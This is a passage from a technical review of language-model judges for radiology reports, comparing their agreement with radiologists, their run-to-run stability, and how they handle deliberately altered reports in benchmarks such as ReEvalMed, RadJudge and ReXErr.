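Huang and colleagues, who built the Jev judge, used this method to compare two ways of combining the same probabilities. On 200 RadEvalExpert pairs, adding up the probabilities of disagreement gave a tau of 0.320 with the radiologists' total errors, while turning them into an F1 score gave 0.111. On RadEvalX the difference was small (0.582 against 0.561), and for significant errors the F1 score was better, at 0.429 against 0.343. Changing only the scoring rule can therefore move a judge further up or down a ranking than most prompt changes do.

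RadMatch's stored records show that a judge needs to count both omissions and unsupported findings. On ReXVal, RadMatch's tau was 0.73 when only errors on reference findings were counted, including omissions, 0.50 when only errors on candidate findings were counted, and 0.79 when both were counted.

Three papers also compare counting every error equally with taking clinical significance into account. CRIMSON and the Jev judge weight each error, while RadMatch leaves out errors in its routine tier.

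| Judge and dataset | Radiologists' target | Tau, all errors equal | Tau, with significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON error total, ReXVal (four sets of 50) | Significant errors | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Jev with seven questions, RadEvalX | Significant errors | 0.343 | 0.396 |
| Jev with seven questions, RadEvalX | Total errors | 0.582 | 0.453 |
| RadMatch, RadEvalExpert | Significant errors | 0.57 | 0.52 |
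| RadMatch, CT benchmark | Significant errors | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| RadMatch, CT benchmark | Total errors | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch, ReXVal | Total errors | 0.79 | 0.72 |

When the radiologists' target is all errors, taking clinical significance into account lowers agreement every time, as expected. When the target is clinically significant errors, it usually raises agreement, but by less than 0.1, and the confidence interval for Jev's gain includes zero.

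RadMatch on RadEvalExpert is the exception, probably because of the mix of errors in that dataset. Radiologists judged an average of 3.94 out of 4.67 errors significant (84%), so a significance filter has little to remove and can easily remove the wrong errors. In the CT benchmark, radiologists judged only 29% significant, so filtering matters more. This difference matters in practice because RadEvalExpert's candidate reports came from real report generators. If most of a generator's errors are significant, a plain count may rank its reports as well as one that sorts errors by significance.

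Tuning the weights more finely is risky. Huang and colleagues tried nine combinations of weights for statements that the other report doesn't address. Halving both weights raised Jev's tau on RadEvalX by 0.053, but on RadEvalExpert the same change added only 0.010 and a different combination performed best. The team kept the default weights because it had compared all nine combinations on the test data.

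### Severity rules written with radiologists

CRIMSON, whose severity levels Baharoon and colleagues wrote with radiologists, shows the most consistent gain in the table. The rubric in the VERT study lowered agreement in three of four tests. The model uses that rubric to convert a whole list of errors into one mark, whereas it uses CRIMSON's rules to decide how much each finding matters, and a program does the arithmetic.

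Both of CRIMSON's error totals come from answers to the same prompt, which contains the radiologists' rules, so comparing them shows only the effect of applying the weights. It doesn't show whether having the rules helps, or whether it matters that clinicians wrote them. To isolate the radiologists' contribution, a team would have to give the same model an equally long and specific set of rules that no clinician had worked on.

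CRIMSON's gain also combines two effects, because its weights reduce benign errors to zero and separate urgent errors from minor ones. Removing benign errors might be enough to produce the gain. The four sets of candidates share the same 50 reference reports, so their results aren't independent, and each confidence interval is about 0.2 wide.

Rules from clinicians don't guarantee a good result. FineRadScore also takes its severity levels from instructions for radiologists, yet in the VERT study it reached a tau of only 0.17 to 0.38 on RadEvalExpert, depending on the model. This may be partly because it assumes every patient is in intensive care.

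Outside medicine, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made language models agree more with one another but not with people. A model can therefore apply a clear rule consistently and still disagree with a radiologist. The paper also cites work on essay scoring in which examples and added context tended to help, while more complicated rubrics made results worse.

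Zhang and colleagues used radiologists' labels to refine the prompt behind Ran Score. After each review of Qwen3-14B's mistakes on 300 reports, they added synonyms, clarified vague descriptions and included positive and negative examples.

With the first prompt, for example, the model missed pneumothorax in reports that described a visceral pleural line, the visible edge of a collapsed lung, without naming the condition. It found only 29% of the pneumothoraces before the refinement and all of them afterwards. Accuracy rose only from 98.3% to 100%, because nearly all the reports had no pneumothorax. The figures imply that only seven of the 300 did, and that the first prompt found two of those.

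The team measured these gains on the same reports it used to refine the prompt. It also ran the final prompt on 150 Chinese reports, where Qwen3-14B was at least 95% accurate on 16 of the 21 labels but only 89.3% accurate on pneumonia and lung opacity. This suggests that the prompt transfers reasonably well, but the team didn't run the original prompt on these reports, so the result doesn't show how much the refinement helped.

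Zhang and colleagues also compared Qwen3-14B with four other models on the 300 reports. They apparently used an earlier prompt, because Qwen's accuracy figures are identical to those from before the refinement. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the refinement would help other models too.

The evidence for Ran Score concerns labelling, the step before grading. Better labels should improve the grading, but the team didn't measure whether Ran Score agreed more closely with radiologists' error counts after the refinement.

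### Worked examples

Examples in a prompt can also convey radiologists' judgment. Bologna and colleagues added examples to VERT's prompt and tested it with GPT-4.1 mini. Each random example contained two reports and a score. Curated examples also showed error counts by category, and some prompts included short illustrations of each type of error.

| Examples in the prompt | RadEvalExpert | RaTE-Eval |
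|---|---|---|
| None | 0.359 | 0.445 |
| 10 random, from RadEvalExpert | 0.405 | 0.490 |
| 10 random, from RaTE-Eval | 0.349 | 0.487 |
| 6 with radiologists' error counts, one per error type | 0.393 | 0.462 |
| 10 with radiologists' error counts, plus illustrations | 0.445 | 0.453 |
| 4 with errors inserted by GPT-4.1 | 0.444 | 0.410 |
| 10 graded by GPT-4.1 mini, plus illustrations | 0.372 | 0.460 |

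On RadEvalExpert, the best prompt used radiologists' annotations and raised tau from 0.359 to 0.445. But four examples with artificial errors raised it to 0.444, so the gain may not come from the radiologists' judgment. The scores in both prompts start at 1 and fall by 0.15 for each significant error. The examples may just teach the model to give scores that follow the number of errors, which is what RadEvalExpert measures.

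On RaTE-Eval, the four artificial examples lowered agreement with the radiologists' ratings from 0.445 to 0.410, which fits this explanation. But the explanation doesn't account for the six annotated examples, which use the same deduction and reached only 0.393 on RadEvalExpert.

Adding more random examples didn't consistently help. On RadEvalExpert, agreement was 0.373 with three random examples from the same dataset and 0.370 with five. Examples from RaTE-Eval slightly lowered agreement on RadEvalExpert, but chest X-ray examples from RadEvalExpert raised it on RaTE-Eval, which covers many parts of the body.

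The team compared ten sets of examples on the test data, so the best set probably looks better than it would on new reports. Developers who use examples should choose them on one set of graded reports and check them on another.

### One question or a whole pipeline

Comparing reports finding by finding is based on the assumption that many small decisions are more reliable than one large one. *RadMatch* tests this by giving the same model, Gemma 4 31B, a single prompt that asks for the number of clinically significant errors.

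| Radiologists' target | Single prompt | RadMatch |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, total errors | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| RadPref, total errors | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CT benchmark, significant errors | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| CT benchmark, total errors | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The single prompt is about as good or better in every row, but it also counts insignificant errors when asked for "clinically significant" ones. On ReXVal it found 1.69 errors per report, close to the radiologists' total of 1.64 and well above their 1.17 significant errors. On RadPref its count agreed slightly more with the insignificant errors (0.65) than with the significant ones (0.61). RadMatch's count separates the two better, with 0.63 for significant and 0.54 for insignificant errors on RadPref, and it matches the radiologists' average number of significant errors on both datasets.

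The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the single prompt ran at temperature 1 and RadMatch at temperature 0. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable next word, while at 1 it picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns to each word.

Huang and colleagues similarly simplified the Jev judge. The full version asks whether the other report supports a finding, and asks six more questions about negation, uncertainty, error type and clinical significance. Dropping those six changed tau with total errors by −0.009 on RadEvalX and +0.001 on RadEvalExpert, and both confidence intervals include zero.

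Most other changes to the Jev judge also had little effect. Shorter definitions of "supported", "contradicted" and "not addressed" changed tau by at most 0.003, and splitting reports into sentences instead of single findings lowered it by about 0.015. Showing Jev only the sentences about the relevant part of the body lowered tau by 0.023 on RadEvalX, though the confidence interval includes zero, and raised the cost of the calls by 56%. This filter also left 11% of the findings with no text to compare against.

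Replacing the model had a much larger effect. When Huang and colleagues gave the same findings and scoring rule to an open model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another, tau on RadEvalX fell from 0.573 to 0.337.

### Judge models and reasoning effort

VERT tested its prompt on RaTE-Eval with ten models, and tau ranged from 0.209 for the open Qwen3-30B to 0.463 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.447, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of GPT-5 (0.409) and GPT-5.6 Luna (0.365).

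RadMatch depends much less on the choice of judge model. Seven of the eight judge models in its ablation reached 0.51 to 0.53 on RadEvalExpert and 0.61 to 0.64 on RadPref. These seven included open models that run on local hardware, as well as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was no better than the open Qwen3.8-27B on ReXVal and did not lead on any other benchmark. Only MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, did much worse (0.38 on RadEvalExpert), because its matching step often failed the program's checks.

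RadMatch's checks and detailed instructions may not be the reason for this stability, because GREEN's plain error count was also fairly stable on RadEvalExpert, at 0.51 to 0.56 with three models from different companies. Counting errors may simply depend less on the model than giving a score does, as long as the model is strong enough. Many models in 2024 were not. When Wang and colleagues tested nine models with the same prompt on ReXVal, GPT-4 reached 0.735, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro about 0.58, and both Llama 2 models considerably less.

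Many current models let users choose how much the model reasons before answering. With GREEN's prompt on RaTE-Eval, Claude Opus's result fell from 0.449 at low effort to 0.359 at medium and 0.200 at high. Claude Sonnet's fell from 0.432 to 0.205. The results of the four GPT models changed by less than 0.08 in either direction. Only Qwen3-30B clearly improved when it reasoned, from 0.041 to 0.285, and it still trailed the commercial models.

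Bologna and colleagues don't establish why this happens. A model that reasons more may flag more small discrepancies and classify some as significant, and GREEN's formula would count these as heavily as a missed pneumothorax. The team tested reasoning effort only with GREEN's prompt, on a dataset with few chest X-rays, so the fall may not carry over to other judges. On ReXVal, Gemma 4 31B's thinking mode made no measurable difference to RadMatch's agreement (+0.004, confidence interval −0.035 to 0.046), but each report took almost eight times as long.

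A judge can still do better when it lists the errors before giving a number. Wang and colleagues got 0.735 when GPT-4 listed the errors and then counted them in a separate step, and 0.693 when it did both in one step.

### Ensembles and fine-tuning

Bologna and colleagues combined the scores of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 into an *ensemble*. A simple average of their VERT scores raised tau on RaTE-Eval to 0.480, compared with 0.463 for the best single model. Averaging their GREEN scores lowered tau from 0.449 to 0.421, probably because the GPT and Gemini judges (0.365 and 0.344) were much weaker than Claude with that prompt.

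A linear regression fitted to 500 expert ratings from RaTE-Eval's training data gives the better judges more weight. With the error counts and matched findings also included, it reached 0.509 for VERT and 0.486 for GREEN. The gain of 0.046 over the best VERT judge requires three commercial models and several hundred graded reports of the same kind, which few developers will have.

Fine-tuning is a better use of that many graded reports, at least for judging reports like those in the training data. Bologna and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 1,486 paragraphs with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The model's tau on RaTE-Eval was 0.209 with VERT's prompt before fine-tuning and 0.578 after, the highest in the study.

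On RadEvalExpert the fine-tuned model reached 0.185, about half of the 0.371 that GPT-4.1 mini achieved with the plain VERT prompt. The two datasets differ in their targets as well as the type of examination. The model learned to predict radiologists' ratings, while RadEvalExpert uses error counts, so some of the fall may come from the change of target. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of examination type, because no test set pairs RadEvalExpert's chest X-ray reports with ratings like those in RaTE-Eval.

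The starting model matters too. Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same GPT-4 gradings. BioMistral, which had already been trained on biomedical text, reached 0.749 on ReXVal, while the general-purpose Mistral reached 0.712.

### Running the same judge twice

A judge that gives the same report a different score each time is hard to use, even if it agrees well with radiologists on average. Two papers seem to disagree about whether RadMatch has this problem. Its developers report that agreement with radiologists varies by at most 0.017 over five runs. Huang and colleagues ran RadMatch five times on 50 pairs from RadEvalExpert and found a tau of only 0.662 between the rankings from different runs.

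Most of the difference comes from the temperature. The RadMatch developers used temperature 0, while Huang and colleagues ran RadMatch on software that sampled at temperature 1 by default. When Huang and colleagues set it to 0, the tau between runs rose to 0.965. In the table, rank consistency is the median of this tau over all pairs of runs, and the last column shows how much a judge's agreement with radiologists varied.

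| Judge | Setting | Pairs with the same score in all five runs | Rank consistency | Standard deviation of tau with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN (distilled) | Always the most probable word | 100% | 1.000 | 0 |
| Jev, one question | Same list of findings each time | 0% | 0.990 | 0.004 |
| RadMatch | Temperature 0 | 82% | 0.965 | 0.010 |
| RadFact | Temperature 0 | 88% | 0.928 | 0.022 |
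| RadMatch | Temperature 1 | 10% | 0.662 | 0.036 |

The two papers also measure different things. The figure of 0.017 is the change in agreement with radiologists over a whole benchmark, where random changes in individual report scores largely cancel out. Rank consistency compares the runs directly, so it shows these changes. At temperature 1, RadMatch's agreement with radiologists varied by only 0.036, even though 90% of the pairs changed score at least once.

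The set-ups also used different judge models. Huang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, while the RadMatch developers used Gemma 4 31B. The developers ran it four times on one server and once on different hardware. The variation of 0.017 comes from their CT benchmark, and the variation on ReXVal and RadEvalExpert was at most 0.004.

Huang and colleagues kept RadMatch at temperature 1 for their main comparison with Jev. On the 50 repeated pairs, lowering the temperature to 0 raised RadMatch's average agreement with radiologists from 0.400 to 0.468, so the main comparison probably understates RadMatch's lead.

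Jev never produced the same score in all five runs because its probabilities shift slightly each time, but these shifts rarely change the order of two reports. Its figures are also somewhat flattering because Huang and colleagues reused the same list of findings in every run, whereas RadMatch and RadFact had to split the reports again each time.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove all variation. Graphics processors handle several requests at once, and small rounding differences can change which word is most probable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a test of general-purpose judges, setting the temperature to 0 reduced the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

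Developers who switch to a newer judge model may lose control over its randomness, because some newer models restrict or remove the temperature setting. CRIMSON runs on GPT-5.2, which doesn't accept a temperature. When the RadMatch team ran CRIMSON five times, only 62% of ReXVal reports and 50% of RadEvalExpert reports kept the same score, and at least one report's score in each dataset changed by 1.0 or more on a scale from −1 to 1. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) tested the grading of student notebooks and found that GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 gave 65% of students the same total in all five runs. GPT-5, which requires a temperature of at least 1, did so for only 13%.

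An overall mark may be less stable than marks for separate points. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that repeated runs at temperature 0 gave stable marks for structured questions but not for whole essays. VERT's overall mark is closer to an essay mark than RadMatch's error count is, so VERT users should check how much the score for a single report varies between runs.

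Averaging several runs, as Baharoon and colleagues do for CRIMSON, reduces random variation but can't correct a consistent bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that each model had its own directional bias, so repeating the scoring made the results more precise without removing the bias.

### Recording the judge's version

Two judge models can agree about equally well with radiologists and still give different scores. On the same RadEvalExpert candidates, the average RadMatch count of significant errors per report was 2.16 with GPT-6 Astra and 2.63 with GPT-4.1, although the two models' tau values were almost the same. Repeated runs of a single judge changed this kind of average by at most 0.03.

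If one team grades its report generator with GPT-4.1 and another uses GPT-6 Astra, the second generator could appear to make about half an error less per report even if the two are equally good. The RadMatch developers recommend publishing the judge model and the version of RadMatch with every score. They chose Gemma 4 31B partly because anyone can keep a copy of its weights and use the same model years later.

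The name used in code to call a commercial model may not identify its version. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used "jev-latest", which always points to the current release, and the team didn't log which version that was. A separate test on the same day returned version 1.13.0, so the main runs probably used it too. Huang and colleagues named version 1.13.0 in their radiology study, so others can repeat their work for as long as the company keeps that version available.

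## Tests with deliberately altered reports

Agreement with radiologists' error counts shows how well a judge ranks reports, but not whether it can distinguish a dangerous error from a harmless difference. Researchers test this more directly by taking a real report and making one change whose clinical importance they believe they know. They then give the judge the original as the reference and the altered version as the candidate. The score should fall if "no pneumothorax" becomes "small pneumothorax", but stay the same if "enlarged heart" becomes "cardiomegaly".

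Tests with altered reports measure a judge's *discrimination*, which is how often it flags clinically significant changes, and its *robustness*, which is how often it leaves harmless changes unpenalised. A judge that flagged every difference would have perfect discrimination but no robustness.

### ReEvalMed: 400 pairs of reports

Li and colleagues built the ReEvalMed test set from 50 randomly chosen MIMIC-CXR reports and 20 ReXVal reports that radiologists had picked for their detail. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote these reports, changing one of 12 aspects at a time: location, severity, description, comparison with earlier studies, negation, imaging modality, size or distance, internal contradiction, uncertainty, terminology, typing and grammar errors, or style. Half of the 400 pairs of original and rewritten reports contain a significant change, and half contain a harmless one.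 Clinicians checked every pair.

| Aspect | Significant change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "left-sided rib fractures" to "right rib fractures" | "left retrocardiac opacity" to "opacity behind the heart on the left side" |
| Negation | "No evidence of pneumothorax" to "Pneumothorax is present" | "No pleural effusion is seen" to "There is no definite pleural effusion" |
| Comparison | Edema "has improved" to "has worsened" | "No interval change" in an effusion to "essentially unchanged" |
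| Uncertainty | Pneumonia "radiographically indeterminate" to "Pneumonia exists" | "A possible infiltrate is suggested" to "An infiltrate is likely present" |
| Terminology | "A cavitary lesion, suggesting tuberculosis" to "A hole, suggesting infection" | "A 3-cm mass" to "A 3-cm lesion" |

Some of these labels are debatable. The rib fractures in the first row are "chronic appearing", and FineRadScore's rubric puts old rib fractures in its lowest severity level. Changing a possible infiltrate to a likely one is labelled harmless, but it could lead a doctor to start antibiotics, so a judge that penalises it isn't clearly wrong.

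Li and colleagues compared each metric's average score on significant errors with its average on harmless changes. GREEN's averages were nearly the same, at 74.3 out of 100 on significant errors and 74.8 on harmless changes. Most of the other metrics did worse. BLEU, for example, averaged 78.5 on significant errors and only 41.9 on harmless changes.

GREEN's two averages have to be read separately because its formula also credits correct findings. A perfect judge would give 75 to a report with three correct findings and one dangerous error, so an average of 74.3 on the significant half could be reasonable. On the harmless half, however, a perfect judge would score 100, so the missing 25 points are a fault.

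The design of the pairs makes that fault look larger. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the significant pairs but shortened the harmless ones, sometimes to just the changed phrase, so that a metric couldn't score well merely because the texts looked alike. When a shortened pair contains only one finding, a single rewording that GREEN wrongly flags can lower the score from 1 to 0.

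GREEN was particularly weak on severity. It averaged between 57 and 70 on harmless severity changes, depending on whether the rewrite omitted, added or altered something, and between 74 and 83 on significant severity errors.

### Ladders of increasing severity

A good judge should also give lower scores as errors get worse. Li and colleagues tested this with four ReXVal reports, each rewritten at five levels:

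- a change of style;
- a minor factual error with no clinical effect;
- one significant error;
- several significant errors, typically three;
- an internal contradiction.

For every metric, the average score fell from the first level to the second and from the third to the fourth, but rose at the other two steps. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences in how much text was altered. The minor factual errors they introduced often changed more words than a single significant error, and a contradiction needs only one inserted sentence.

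With only four reports per level, one odd rewrite can shift an average considerably. The order of the last two levels is also questionable. In the published examples, the fourth level adds a consolidation, a moderate effusion and a small pneumothorax to a report that had described none of them. The fifth describes a catheter as removed and later as malpositioned. A judge that weighted errors by harm would probably rate the fourth level as worse and therefore fail the test.

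Yang and colleagues built a much larger test set from 2,448 real reports, each with five levels of corruption, to test their own judge, RadSEM, which splits reports into single statements and gives no credit for matching two statements that can't both be true. RadSEM put neighbouring levels in the right order 95.0% of the time and all five levels in the right order for 81.9% of reports. If its errors on the four neighbouring pairs were independent, it would order all five levels correctly for about 81% of reports (0.95⁴), so its mistakes seem to be scattered over many reports rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones.

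In a second test, RadSEM ranked a rewrite with synonyms above one with antonyms in 597 of 599 cases. The results are impressive, but the same team designed the judge and the tests, and the antonym test checks for exactly the contradictions that RadSEM's matching rule forbids.

### Eight language models on the same pairs

*Beyond Scalar Scores*, a follow-up from June 2026, replaced ReEvalMed's average scores with a yes-or-no decision. The judge lists the differences between two reports and labels each one critical, significant or insignificant. If any difference is critical or significant, the pair counts as significant. Discrimination is the share of the 200 significant pairs that the judge classifies correctly, and robustness is the same share for the 200 harmless pairs.

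The team tested eight models in two ways. In the one-pass setup, the models identified the differences and rated their severity in response to a single prompt. In the two-pass setup, they listed the differences in one call and rated the severity of each in a separate call.

| Judge model | One pass: discrimination | One pass: robustness | Two passes: discrimination | Two passes: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
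| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% | 64.0% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 100.0% | 23.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

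In one pass, six of the eight models caught at least 94% of the significant errors but also penalised 36% to 92% of the harmless changes. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well at both catching significant errors and accepting harmless changes. All three leading commercial models in the table have successors, so the pattern matters more than the individual scores.

MedGemma-4B's odd one-pass result is more likely due to a gap in the scoring rule than to the model flagging harmless changes far more often than dangerous ones. A judge that lists no differences, or answers in the wrong format, fits neither class and is probably marked wrong on both halves of the test.

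Low robustness matters more as report generators improve, because more of the remaining differences between drafts and references are harmless. Suppose 100 drafts all differ from their references, but only 20 contain a significant error. At its one-pass rates, GPT-5.1 would flag about 20 of those 20 drafts and 46 of the other 80, so only 30% of its flags would be right. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 59% would be right. If 80 of the 100 drafts had significant errors, 87% of GPT-5.1's flags and 96% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's would be right.

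#### How the published judges did

Judges such as GREEN and CRIMSON return a score, so the team had to choose a cut-off below which a pair counts as significant. It used the same 400 pairs to choose the cut-off that gave the best result on the weaker half, which slightly inflates every result.

| Judge or metric | Discrimination | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
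| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% | 77.5% |
| RadFact | 80.0% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% | 47.5% |
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

CRIMSON and FineRadScore, which both have explicit severity levels, performed best and were statistically tied. GREEN performed no better than chance. This version of CRIMSON apparently ran on a fine-tuned MedGemma, while RadFact and FineRadScore ran on GPT-5.1, so the metrics differ in judge model as well as rubric.

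BLEU's result exposes a weakness in the test. If BLEU is right on only 19% of each half, the opposite rule, which counts a pair as significant when the two texts share *more* words, would be right on about 81% and beat CRIMSON without any medical knowledge. This is probably because the harmless pairs were shortened, and changing one phrase in a short text removes a large fraction of the shared words. A language model with a fixed prompt hasn't learned this shortcut, but a judge tuned on ReEvalMed could.

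### Separating detection from severity

Using two passes lets a model judge severity without also searching for differences, which may improve its judgment. The average of discrimination and robustness rose for three models, fell for four and stayed the same for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.1 gained about 12 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 13. LingShu-32B, the second-best judge in one pass, became almost useless in two because it penalised nearly every harmless change.

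The scoring rule helps explain why splitting the task can make the results worse. A pair counts as significant if any one difference is significant, so every extra difference found in the first pass adds another chance of a mistake in the second. If the first pass lists five harmless differences and the second has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each, the judge will wrongly flag the pair about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The second pass also can't catch an error that the first one missed.

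The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the task into two passes, because the second call receives severity criteria for the specific aspect, while the one-pass prompt has only general definitions of the three levels. Some of GPT-5.1's gain may come from these criteria. Because the results vary so much, developers need to test both versions with the model they plan to use.

The models also often misclassified the errors they found. With two passes, GPT-5.1 assigned 113 errors to "description", although only 60 belonged there. The benchmark doesn't penalise misclassification or check that the flagged difference is the one the researchers inserted, so a judge can get full marks on discrimination for the wrong reason.

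### A small judge trained on altered reports

The team trained the two small judges, built on Qwen3-8B and MedGemma-4B, on Claude Sonnet 4.5's altered reports. It first trained them on the correct answers, then used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The preferred answer had the correct severity label, and the rejected answer had the opposite one.

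With one pass, MedGemma-4B's discrimination rose from 49.0% to 60.5% after the first stage and 75.5% after the second, while its robustness rose from 9.0% to 93.0% and then fell to 80.0%. Qwen3-8B did best with two passes, reaching 78.5% discrimination and 70.5% robustness. These are good results for models this small, and a hospital could run either one on its own hardware.

The paper describes the trained judges as better than medical models with 32 billion parameters, which is true of the balance between the two measures but not of the average. LingShu-32B averaged 81.8% in one pass with no extra training, while the trained MedGemma-4B averaged 77.8%, the same as CRIMSON.

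The training labels are also imperfect. A clinician reviewed 400 of the 4,000 pairs and flagged 28. In one, Claude had left the report unchanged, yet it was labeled a significant error. In another, Claude had changed a normal report to describe an unreadable study that needed repeating. The clinician considered this harmless because the patient would only need another X-ray. But under the usual definition, an error that changes follow-up is significant, so the original label is defensible.

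To check the judges on other data, the team this time used GPT-5.5 to alter 50 reports from Open-i, the public collection that supplied RadEvalX's references. RadFact, FineRadScore, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the trained MedGemma-4B all scored 100% on both measures, which the team attributes to Open-i reports being short and simple. RadFact's robustness was only 56% on ReEvalMed, so a judge's robustness score depends heavily on the reports in the test.

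### RadJudge: ranking difficult cases

RadJudge, from the CRIMSON paper, tests whether a judge ranks several candidate reports for the same reference correctly. Baharoon and colleagues wrote 30 cases, three in each of ten categories, and kept an expected order only if three heart and lung radiologists agreed on it. A judge passes a case if it ranks the candidates in that order. If the radiologists considered two candidates equivalent, the judge's scores for them must be within 0.01 of each other.

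CRIMSON passed all 30 cases, GREEN passed 10, and no other metric passed more than eight. GREEN passed all three location cases, two of three on clinical practicality and two of three on partial credit. It failed every case on patient context, false findings, normal findings and clinical significance.

These categories closely follow CRIMSON's own design, in which benign findings have no weight, the patient's age matters and a misplaced finding earns partial credit. GREEN doesn't receive the patient's age, so it can't pass a case where the right order depends on age. The tie rule also suits CRIMSON, which gives two reports identical scores if they differ only in benign findings.

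RadJudge therefore shows that CRIMSON applies its principles correctly and that three radiologists agreed with the results. It can't show that CRIMSON is three times as good as GREEN, because the people who chose the principles also chose the cases. ReEvalMed gives more independent support because its developers had no part in CRIMSON. CRIMSON clearly beats GREEN there too, but only matches FineRadScore.

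### Injected errors and missed omissions

The tests so far mostly measure whether a judge notices one change. Bologna and colleagues tested whether judges can count several errors. They had GPT-4.1 insert one, two or three significant errors into RaTE-Eval reference reports. Each altered report contained only false findings or only omissions. A second GPT-4.1 call checked whether each altered report was medically plausible, and the team dropped reports that still failed after five new attempts. An expert who read 100 of the remaining reports found six implausible.

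The judges found most of the false findings, whether a report had one, two or three. They also found single omissions, but undercounted when a report had two or three. The table shows the tau between the number of errors inserted and the number found by GPT-4.1 mini as the judge model.

| Judge | False findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| VERT | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| VERT with 10 examples | 0.87 | 0.74 |

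Examples in the prompt didn't help. An omission is probably harder to detect because nothing in the candidate points to it, so the judge has to check the candidate for each finding in the reference. The model may also merge several missing findings into one error. Both prompts also tell the judge to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports, which may add to the problem. Judges such as RadFact and RadMatch go through the reference finding by finding, which should help, but Bologna and colleagues didn't include them in this test.

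A judge that undercounts omissions will overrate a generator that writes short, incomplete reports. If a draft matches three findings and omits three significant ones, its GREEN score should be 3/6 = 0.50, but a judge that counts only two of the omissions would give it 3/5 = 0.60.

Results from chest CT reports similarly hint that GREEN may miss some errors when a report contains more than one. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) used an open language model to insert one, two or many errors into reference reports. GREEN's average score fell by 0.08 after one error, 0.13 after two and 0.61 after many. If the second error had lowered the score as much as the first, the fall after two would have been about 0.16. GREEN may have missed some second errors, but the language model may also have failed to insert them, since nobody independently checked its edits. BERTScore fell by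 only 0.02 even with many errors.

The pattern is different on real generated reports, where most judges in the same study overcounted significant errors in the better drafts and undercounted them in the worse ones. VERT with GPT-4.1 mini came closest to the radiologists' counts, and GREEN's prompt with Qwen3-8B did worst.

The two results are compatible. An altered report is identical to its reference except for the inserted errors, so a judge has few other differences to mistake for errors. A real draft words nearly everything differently, and a judge with low robustness will count some of those differences as significant errors. Qwen3-8B's 8% robustness in *Beyond Scalar Scores* fits this explanation.

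### Altered sentences from ReXErr

*ReXErr* (2024) describes a method, developed with radiologists, for inserting errors that imitate common mistakes made by AI systems and people. Huang and colleagues used its sentence-level data to test which changes their judge, Jev, detects. They gave Jev 8,723 altered sentences and 10,790 unchanged ones, each with the complete original report.

The tests use AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a random altered sentence as less well supported than a random unchanged one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recall is the share of altered sentences that Jev gave less than a 50% chance of being supported.

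| Inserted error | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Added medical device | 0.989 | 94.5% |
| Changed location | 0.984 | 89.5% |
| False negation | 0.977 | 91.9% |
| Changed severity | 0.975 | 84.9% |
| False finding | 0.947 | 84.4% |
| Changed device name | 0.923 | 66.9% |
| Word replaced by one that sounds the same | 0.648 | 9.4% |
| Typing error | 0.562 | 2.9% |
| Repetition | 0.485 | 0.3% |

Jev detects changed facts very well but misses nearly all language errors. Ignoring typing errors is mostly an advantage when judging clinical content, but some language errors can change the meaning, and a repetitive draft takes a radiologist longer to read.

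The types of error included in the test affect which judge scores higher. Across all error types, the open model that recognises whether one sentence follows from another had a slightly higher AUROC than Jev (0.897 against 0.890). When language errors, which make up 19% of the altered sentences, were excluded and only factual errors counted, Jev had the higher AUROC (0.968 against 0.961).

This test provides little evidence about robustness, because the unchanged sentences also appear word for word in the original report, so a judge that only searched for identical text would do very well. Huang and colleagues left out the dataset's 346 neutral rewrites, which would have been a harder test. The 11 error types also don't include omissions, which the other judges handled worst.

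Huang and colleagues also tested whether Jev could name the type of error in 2,000 pairs of whole reports. For reports with a wrong location, it attributed 47% of the total error score to false findings and only 34% to location. It had much the same problem with severity errors. Jev usually detects that something is wrong, but its error categories aren't reliable enough for a developer to know what to fix.

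### What inserted errors leave out

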